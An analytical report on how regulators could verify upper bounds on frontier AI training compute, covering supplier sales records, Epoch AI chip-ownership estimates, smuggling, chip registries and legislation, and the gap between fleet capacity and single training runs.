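A checker can ask a cloud company how many chip-hours it supplied only if the checker knows which company to ask. Every upper bound on training compute is similarly limited to the hardware the checker knows about. A developer that leaves 32,500 H100s off its list can do 10^26 FLOP on them in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and no calculation based on the list will include that compute.

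The developer's own records can't prove that its hardware list is complete. An auditor could trace every line of the asset register to an invoice and find every sampled server in its rack, yet still miss a cluster that an affiliate bought from an unfamiliar reseller. The best outside evidence that the list is complete is usually the sales records of the companies that supplied the chips.

### Comparing the list with suppliers' sales

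Suppose a developer lists 24,000 H100s. The checker asks Nvidia, the server builders and the distributors for every sale to the developer and its affiliates, and these total 29,000 chips. Of these, 1,500 were still in transit on the date of the list, the suppliers had taken back 500 faulty ones, and another company confirms that it bought 1,000 second-hand from the developer. That leaves 26,000, which is 2,000 more than the developer listed. At 40% utilisation, those 2,000 chips could do about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and would pass the EU threshold in less than five months.

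The checker should start with the chip makers and follow all their sales until every chip has a known holder. Relying on the developer to name its suppliers is less safe, because a developer that hides a purchase will hide the seller too. Tracing sales is easier because there are few makers. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US chip registry before the 2024 election, put Nvidia and AMD at more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers at the time rented out access to their chips instead of selling them.

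Following the sales is harder, because even Nvidia doesn't know exactly who ends up with its chips. It uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate what its indirect customers bought, according to the annual report that Epoch AI quotes. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's count of sales through hardware partners was reportedly 50,000 chips too low.

The total must also exclude unsold stock. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, equal to about 30% of its recent quarterly sales, and server builders held more.

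### Epoch AI's estimate of who owns Nvidia's chips

An outside researcher can't see individual sales but can attempt a rougher version of the same comparison worldwide. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each maker sold by dividing its revenue by average prices, then allocates the chips to the largest buyers.

Nvidia's comments on its earnings give the largest buyers' combined share of its data-centre revenue, but the figures are easy to misread because the group of buyers has changed. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of this revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers", a group that also included Meta, made up slightly more than half. The big companies' share had therefore fallen, even though the two figures look almost the same.

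Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that share among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which is about 21% of its data-centre revenue. Their estimates for the smaller buyers were less consistent. In August 2024 they put Google at 7% and Amazon at 6%, but by January 2025 they put Google at 5.6% and Amazon at 7.5%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon bought 196,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Google 169,000, but its total for all buyers was well below Epoch AI's.

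Epoch AI then adjusted the shares for 2025 to fit Nvidia's statements. In 2024 Microsoft, Amazon and Google together had 37% and Oracle presumably had less than 8%, so the four had less than 45%. If Nvidia's figure of about 50% is right, they gained at least five points. Epoch AI divided the gain among Oracle, Amazon and Google, and raised Meta's share because of its capital spending.

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Chips bought in 2025 |
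|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | 930,000 |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | 580,000 |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | 400,000 |
| Google | 8% | 9% | 400,000 |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | 310,000–360,000 |

The last column is a rough conversion that applies each share to revenue of $200 billion and assumes $45,000 per installed chip.

Counting earlier purchases, Epoch AI estimates that these five companies own around 60% of all Nvidia computing power, measured in H100-equivalents. xAI owns at least 3%, and CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner. Roughly a quarter of the total has no itemised owner. Much of that probably belongs to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. There are at least dozens of them. Some of it is in national projects outside the United States, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue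 in 2025.

The five companies' share is higher when the count includes other makers' chips, because Google and Amazon have large stocks of chips they designed themselves. By the end of 2025, the five companies held 71% of all the computing power that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024.

### What a regulator could notice about one developer

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of all Nvidia's AI chip sales since 2022, which implies a total of roughly 18 million. A quarter of that total, about 4.5 million, has no itemised owner. A start-up hiding 32,500 H100s would account for 0.7% of those 4.5 million, so a regulator could not notice it from these estimates.

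The estimates are more useful for a hyperscaler. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that either Google or Amazon had a share as low as 5% (about 220,000 chips) or as high as 15% (about 670,000) in 2025. If Google's list showed only 150,000 Nvidia chips bought that year, a regulator would have good reason to question it. But a list of 400,000 would fall within that range even if Google had bought 600,000. The missing 200,000, if they were GB200s, could do about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, which is 16 times California's threshold.

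Better disclosure narrows the range, but the remaining uncertainty can still be larger than the hardware needed for a big training run. The 90% interval for CoreWeave's working fleet, which is based on the company's own power figures, is 47,000 H100-equivalents wide, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 32,500. There is much less evidence for AMD's chips, and Epoch AI's interval for Meta's share of the main AMD models sold in 2025 runs from 30% to 60%.

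xAI's figure has a different weakness. Epoch AI gets it by adding up the capacity of the company's two known Colossus sites, so chips at an undisclosed site would be missing from the estimate as well as from the company's list.

A regulator can therefore use public estimates to detect a hyperscaler that leaves around half of its purchases off its list. To find a single hidden cluster, the regulator needs the suppliers' itemised sales, and probably the legal power to demand them.

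### Chips smuggled to China

Even itemised sales records can show the wrong holder. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. That is roughly 2% to 9% of everything Nvidia has sold since 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate for official sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100-equivalents, so smugglers may have delivered more computing power than Nvidia's authorised sellers. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with its chips into China.

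Most of these smuggled chips probably appear in Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI thinks they mainly went through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia, so the invoices would show those companies as the buyers. The world total would still be about right, but the chips would be counted under the wrong company.

The high end of the range is more than five times the low end, which shows how little anyone outside the trade knows. The low end is close to the total from specific allegations of diverted or missing chips. Even 300,000 H100-equivalents could do about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, though no single developer is likely to have all of them. A checker trying to show that a Chinese developer's claim is impossible shouldn't treat official sales as the limit on its hardware.

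### Keeping a record of who holds each chip

The registry that Convergence Analysis examined would record each chip when the manufacturer makes it, and every later seller would report the transfer. To test a developer's list, a regulator would look up all the chips registered to the developer and its affiliates. Sellers would have a reason to report sales, because an unreported chip would stay under the seller's name and the seller would have to explain at the next inspection why it couldn't produce the chip.

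Following a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction would be cheaper than following every chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for the use of known data centres, and making sure that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Sampling the chain of custody would help with the second task. The inspector would draw serial numbers from the manufacturer's production list, and each chip's last recorded holder would have to show the chip or prove that it had been sold or destroyed. Unlike a sample from the developer's list, this sample could include chips that the developer left off.

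If Nvidia's 18 million H100-equivalents were all H100s, an inspector would need to sample about 1,660 serial numbers for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 32,500 hidden chips. The sample would probably also include between 28 and 150 smuggled chips, and the inspector would have to investigate all of these to find the three or so hidden chips expected in the sample.

Proof of destruction is important because a developer could hide chips by claiming that they broke down. At the replacement rates on the Delta supercomputer, operators would replace 72,000 to 144,000 chips a year out of 18 million. A developer could therefore claim to have scrapped 32,500 chips over several years without attracting attention, unless someone had to inspect the remains.

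Questioning people may be easier than tracing chips. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, all of which could also reveal hidden data centres. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A secret site with 32,500 H100s would need about 48 megawatts before cooling, so its builders, electricity supplier and technicians would all know something was there.

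The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would locate existing chips by combining supply-chain tracking with mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence gathering and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from production onwards. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

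That limit closely matches the training ban, because sixteen H100s running at full 8-bit speed for a year would do almost exactly 10^24 operations. It would also make enforcement simpler, because an inspector who found 17 H100s in an unmonitored building could identify a violation without knowing what the chips had computed. MIRI's researchers accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

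### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a tracking law in the United States is a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require exporters of advanced AI chips to adopt some way of tracking them. House members introduced it in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The Chip Security Act doesn't necessarily require a tracking device. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have accepted regular on-site audits or inventories, certifications by American companies that all their chips are accounted for, or signals between a chip and a trusted server. A stricter August text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required a mechanism that permits location verification. The version the committee approved again allows audits, attestations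 or trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

In July 2026 senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with two others on chip exports and chipmaking equipment (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the idea on 3 December, which Politico described as his first show of support (quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

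Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that the head of one advocacy group saw up to a 65% chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing.

The act would help most with checking training compute on chips in other countries. If the Commerce Department chose inventories or audits, a checker could compare them with a foreign developer's list. Location signals would help less, since several companies may have chips in one building. The act wouldn't require any reports from a developer that bought all its chips for use in the United States, so it would do little to help California enforce its threshold.

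### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The association's objection hardly applies to audits and inventories, which need no new technology.

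The government's share of the cost looks small. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, about the price of 270 chips in finished racks. The office doesn't estimate what the security mechanisms would cost exporters, which could be much more. Exporters could also face delays. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, worries that new export rules will slow down business with properly vetted buyers. The executive still supports extra safeguards and says his company will use Nvidia's tracking software if it helps customers get approval.

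Confidentiality is a more serious concern. A full registry would reveal how fast each developer was expanding and where its data centres were, which would be useful to competitors and foreign spies. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computing and using methods that protect confidential data. To test one developer's list, a regulator needs only that developer's serial numbers, and it doesn't have to publish them. It would still need a secure database, because the registry would have to cover everyone.

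A registry that records chips at the factory also leaves out those already sold. This gap would matter less over time if sales kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so by the end of 2025, a registry begun that January would probably have covered more than half of the computing power Nvidia had sold since 2022. But old chips can still train models, and the unregistered ones would be more than enough for a secret run.

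Software can add some of those older chips to the record. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its location-checking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin, though CoreWeave alone runs about five times that many. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)). The requirement also depends on cloud companies cooperating, and a company that was hiding chips would have a strong reason to leave them out.

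Transfer reports are meant to cover resale, but American law has limited reach when one foreign company sells to another. Convergence Analysis suggests expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that didn't report could then lose access to future chips. Convergence Analysis expects allies to object to the extra surveillance, and it thinks the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would need more money from Congress to enforce a registry.

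Nvidia may be able to apply similar pressure without a new law. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for their customer lists and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. A regulator with access to those lists could look for a developer that rents far more chips than it has declared. Nvidia hasn't published the requirement and declined to comment on it.

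None of these measures covers chips that China makes for itself. Huawei is unlikely to give American regulators its sales records, and Epoch AI doesn't try to divide Huawei's chips among individual Chinese companies. The resulting gap is small for developers outside China, because Huawei has reportedly offered foreign customers only a few thousand AI chips, but it could be very large for a Chinese developer. MIRI's proposed treaty would close it by making China one of the two leading members and tracking its production too. Without something like that, a checker who wants a safe upper bound on a Chinese developer's hardware has to assume the developer could have used any of Huawei's output and any of the smuggled chips.

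## How far a fleet's capacity overstates one training run

A complete hardware list shows the most computing a developer's whole fleet could have done, but developers almost never use the whole fleet to train one model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 at about 386,000 H100-equivalents, enough to supply those H100-hours in less than six hours. To draw useful conclusions about a single model, the checker has to find out what the rest of the fleet was doing.

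### What five developers had at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates cover the computing power that five developers had for research, training and serving users. They include rented chips and leave out chips that a parent company uses for something else.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
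| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the methods and gives a slightly different figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000. The estimate for OpenAI rests on the best evidence because the company disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the power into chips much as it did for CoreWeave. Its separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending was 1.64 million, very close to the power-based estimate.

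The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

The width of these intervals matters little to a checker, because even the exact size of OpenAI's or SpaceXAI's fleet wouldn't show whether a 10^26 FLOP training run took place. The 32,500 H100s that could do such a run in 90 days are only 2% of OpenAI's estimated fleet and 5% of SpaceXAI's.

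### Other businesses and users

Google and Meta own many more chips than their AI labs use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 69% were running and the rest had yet to go into service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 80% of the computing power sold worldwide was running if installation takes one quarter, and 60% if it takes two.

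Epoch AI then assigns DeepMind 46% of Google's running chips. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half. Under this estimate, DeepMind had less than a third of the computing power that Google owned.

Meta divides its chips between its AI lab and the recommender systems that choose the posts and adverts people see. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on AI clusters, records a disclosure from 2024 that these systems took 50% of Meta's GPU infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of Meta's chips were running in 2025 and that the lab had about half of those. It admits that this split is rough, and gives a range of 33% to 80% for the lab's share. Meta must know the split much more precisely, so a checker with access should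 ask for its internal allocation records.

Developers also need chips to run their finished models for users, which is called inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024, inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

A developer doesn't control all the chips that run its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and running them there may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. OpenAI can't use those chips for training, so they don't count toward the capacity it controls.

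### Experiments and final runs

Most of the computing that developers call research and development doesn't go into the models they release. Epoch AI concluded this from a breakdown of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024 and $5 billion on research and training together.

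Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs that produced the released versions of OpenAI's models. It counted models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, because companies pay for a run some months before the release. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations and converted that to dollars.

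OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million, roughly 10% of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

GPT-4.5 probably made up most of the $500 million. By Epoch AI's mid-range estimates, it used about 63,000 H100s for four months and cost about $390 million. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents that year, so it may have been 200,000 halfway through the year. On these numbers, GPT-4.5 used about a third of the fleet for a third of the year, or roughly a ninth of the year's chip-days. The fleet's capacity would therefore overstate the run about threefold if measured over those four months and about ninefold if measured over the whole year.

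*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the documents they published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development computing, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

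MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute isn't public. Without them, the figure drops to 12.2%. The estimates also measure spending, and a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs, because researchers' chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. Final runs therefore probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

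The share of a fleet's capacity used for one training run can change quickly within a year. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled that year.

### Failures, and the size of the whole gap

Hardware failures take away much less capacity. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a study of network faults, collects figures from several large runs. ByteDance kept 9,600 GPUs doing useful training 97% of the time over three months, despite 38,236 failures that its systems detected directly and 5,948 that they inferred. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and still did useful work more than 90% of the time. Beam's pretraining did useful work only 77% of the time, which is unusually low. Chips can also sit idle between jobs. Developers rarely publish how often this happens, and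 the Epoch AI estimates count chips as in use whenever they are available.

The last column of the table shows the number by which each of these factors multiplies the gap between the fleet's capacity and the compute used in a single run.

| What takes the capacity | Evidence | Share left for the run | Gap multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips not yet running | Google and Meta, 2025 | 69–74% | 1.4 |
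| The parent's other businesses | Google and Meta, 2025 | 46–52% | 1.9–2.2 |
| Serving users | OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | 50–74% | 1.4–2 |
| Experiments and unreleased models | OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai | 10–23% | 4–10 |
| Other released models | OpenAI and MiniMax | 45–80% | 1.2–2.2 |
| Failures during the run | ByteDance, Meta and Reflection | 77–97% | 1.03–1.3 |

For an independent developer, the product of the last four rows is between 7 and 60. For a lab inside a company like Google or Meta, the product of all six is between 20 and 190. The extremes are unlikely because they require every factor to be at the same end of its range, but a gap of 20 times or more is common. These figures exclude the usual loss from running below peak speed, which is another factor of 2.5 at 40% utilisation.

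The table leaves out chips that are too old or too far away to join a run. These chips often run experiments or serve users, so including them would count the same chips twice. It is still useful to measure them separately. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI had about three Hopper chips (the H100 generation) for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a run that used only Blackwells could draw on about 63% of the fleet's computing power.

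### Llama 3.1 405B

Two models from 2024 have published figures for both the training run and the fleet, and they show how far a fleet's capacity can exceed what one run uses. Both examples are dated, because the largest runs today use far more computing power.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. In March 2024, during that run, Meta (2024) repeated its goal of having nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the run at 30.84 million GPU-hours, or 78 days if Meta had used all 16,384 chips throughout.

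Over those 78 days, 600,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed could do 4.0 × 10^27 operations, about 106 times the 3.8 × 10^25 that the model took. Chips that weren't part of the run account for a factor of about 37, and utilisation and downtime account for the remaining factor of three.

The figure of 600,000 H100-equivalents was Meta's goal for the end of 2024. By that spring, it had announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, a total of 49,152 chips, which is only three times as many as the run used. Its whole fleet at the time was somewhere between 49,152 and 600,000, so a checker who used the year-end goal would overstate the gap between the fleet and the run.

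### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. This low cost estimate drew wide attention in January 2025.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. Some readers took this as proof that the company had lied about the run. The table compares the two models, using 16-bit peak rates for both.

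| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 16,384 | 2,048 |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million |
| Length with all chips in use | 78 days | 57 days |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Claimed or planned fleet, in H100-equivalents | 600,000 | about 24,500 |
| Fleet divided by run, in H100-equivalents | 37 | 12 |
| Fleet's theoretical ceiling divided by training compute | 106 | 36 |

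DeepSeek's 50,000 Hopper chips equal only 24,500 H100s in capacity because most of them were H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's peak rate. Heise's *DeepSeek* lists 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s that aren't part of the 50,000. Heise suspects that this mixture led to a claim by the head of Scale AI, a data company, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which would have been twice as powerful. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit, so a checker should double the fleet's ceiling, which raises the last ratio from 36 to 72.

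The small run and the large fleet can both be real. DeepSeek says in its report that its total leaves out earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues don't dispute the GPU-hours, but they object to treating the price of one run as the cost of developing the model. They also say that DeepSeek shared the chips, which were in more than one place, with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and that the two companies used them for trading, inference and research as well as training.

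The run's share of the fleet's capacity is also plausible. The 20,000 H100s and H800s alone could supply 175 million chip-hours a year, and the run used 1.6% of that. If final runs made up 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research computing, as they did at the other three companies, the research behind V3 would have taken 12 million to 29 million chip-hours. That would still leave most of the year's capacity for other work.

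DeepSeek's figures also pass a test that doesn't depend on the size of its fleet. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-operations rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by the reported pretraining GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, which is 17% of the 8-bit peak and almost the same absolute rate as Llama's average. If DeepSeek had used ten times as many GPU-hours for the same computation, its utilisation would have been below 2%, which is hard to believe of engineers this good. But it could have trained on more text than it reported, and a list of its chips couldn't rule that out.

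### Two runs from 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. The article's text gives the figure as server racks, but at 72 GPUs per rack, they would hold 7.2 million GPUs, with at least as much computing power as Nvidia had sold in total by the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs.

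Those 100,000 chips have about the same computing power as 253,000 H100s. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had about seven times that capacity. Epoch AI expects the fleet to more than triple during 2026, so by the middle of the year the ratio may have been 12 or higher. If Brockman's remark is accurate, a checker can also cap every earlier OpenAI run at 100,000 GPUs, however large the fleet was.

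Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 was a much smaller run and is better documented. Lockwood reports that Microsoft trained it on 8,192 GB200s in one cluster at one site, dropped to 4,096 for the last stage, and spent 90% of the time on useful training (90% goodput). Like Reflection, Microsoft appears to have used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, so about 9,216 were installed.

Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the model it built from this base has 35 billion active parameters. Training on about 33.5 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Microsoft bought about 930,000 Nvidia chips in 2025 alone, more than 110 times as many as it used for the run. Most of them serve cloud customers, including OpenAI, so one can infer almost nothing about the size of Microsoft's own models from its purchases.

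### From the fleet to one cluster

The checker can get a much lower upper limit on the run's compute by finding the largest group of chips that could have worked together on it. Meta's figures from around the end of 2024 show how much lower this limit can be. The largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released.

| What the checker counts | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the run |
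|---|---|---|
| Chips Meta owned | 829,000 | 26 |
| Chips in operation | 562,000 | 18 |
| Chips available to its AI lab | 248,000 | 8 |
| Largest known cluster | 100,000 | 3 |
| Chips in the run | 32,000 | 1 |

The first three figures are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the 248,000 could be anywhere from 124,000 to 480,000. The cluster figure is more reliable because Meta announced it and an inspector could count the chips.

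An upper bound based on a single cluster helps less when a developer keeps nearly all its accelerators at one or two sites. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI probably had about 276,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and 278,000 at Colossus 2. Counting either site alone excludes only a little over half of its fleet.

A checker can use a cluster to lower the bound only if they know when it started working. Colossus 1 opened in September 2024 with 100,000 chips, and a second 100,000 were running by February 2025. xAI released Grok 2 in August 2024, before the site opened, after training it on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. A checker who used Colossus 1's first 100,000 chips as the bound for Grok 2 would overstate the available chips by a factor of five.

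The network layout shows which chips can exchange data fast enough to share a training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the cluster Meta used for the 405B model. Each rack held 16 GPUs, and 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 GPUs that could all communicate at full speed. Eight pods formed the 24,576-GPU cluster, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to communicate across them at full speed at once.

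Meta used 16,384 chips in a single run, more than five times the 3,072 in a pod, by arranging the work so that the heaviest traffic stayed within servers and pods. The right upper bound was therefore the whole cluster of 24,576 chips, 1.5 times the number used, rather than one pod. Meta's other cluster of the same size used a different kind of network, and the company trained smaller Llama 3 models on that kind of network. A checker can therefore use a network diagram to exclude a separate cluster, but it is risky to exclude part of a cluster just because some of its links are slow.

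Scheduler records can narrow the bound further. A scheduler is software that assigns chips to jobs, and its log should show how many chips each job had and when. Meta's scheduler is called MAST. A log for Llama 3.1 405B would show stages with 8,192 chips as well as 16,384, and one for MAI-Base-1 would show the drop to 4,096.

Developers differ in what they count as part of a run, so the checker should ask for the log of every job in the period. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) publishes an unusually detailed record for a small model, with seven entries that add up to about 53,000 GPU-hours. The total leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experiments, but one entry includes all the time a cluster was reserved for the job, including startup and failure recovery. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean the total may not be comparable with another developer's.

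### Training across several sites

A cluster bound assumes that the run stayed in one cluster, but developers are increasingly able to combine several. Nvidia now lists "scale-across" networking, which connects data centres, among the things large training runs need. There is little public evidence that any particular frontier model was trained this way. Wccftech quotes OpenAI crediting Azure "data centers", in the plural, when it released GPT-5.2, but OpenAI may have used different sites for different jobs.

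The simplest method gives each site a full copy of the model and a different part of the training text. After each batch, the sites combine the corrections their copies calculated, so the copies stay identical. The Llama 3 paper describes using a version of this method across the slowest links in the training cluster, because it tolerates delay better than the other ways of splitting the work.

Llama's figures give an idea of how fast a connection between two sites would need to be. With 16,384 chips, each batch of 16 million tokens took about six seconds. The corrections for 405 billion parameters, at four bytes each, come to 1.6 terabytes. Sending them every six seconds takes about 2.2 terabits a second in each direction, as much as five or six of the cluster's GPUs can send through their own network links. A real connection would need to be several times faster, because the chips have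 to calculate the corrections before sending them. Dedicated optical fibre could still carry that, since one pair of fibres can carry tens of terabits a second.

Distance alone is therefore a poor reason to leave a site out of the bound. The checker should find out whether the developer has leased high-capacity fibre between its sites and, if it has, add their chips together. For example, Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic, and that an Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, had 200,000. Adding the Mississippi site to the Indiana campus could raise the bound from about 39% of Anthropic's estimated fleet to 56%.

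### Training work on chips that serve users

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data loosen the bound even more, because much of the work is running a model to produce text. Chips that normally serve users can do this without fast links to the training cluster, since they need only an up-to-date copy of the model and send back text, which takes up very little space. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8-bit precision, which can be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in less than a minute.

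*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek serves its models on H800s, the same kind of chip it used for training. Each chip generates about 1,850 tokens a second. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter (training on one takes six), so each chip does about 1.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 14% of its 16-bit peak.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 such chips and uses them to produce training data for eight hours every night, when demand is low. In 90 nights, they would do about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's entire pretraining. None of those chips would be in the training cluster, and all of them would serve users during the day.

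Compute used to generate training data counts toward the EU threshold when the data stays private, but DeepSeek's own accounts show how easily a total can omit it. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning data generated by a model in its R1 series. The V3 report's cost table has no line for generating that data, and it lists only 5,000 GPU-hours for everything after pretraining and context extension.

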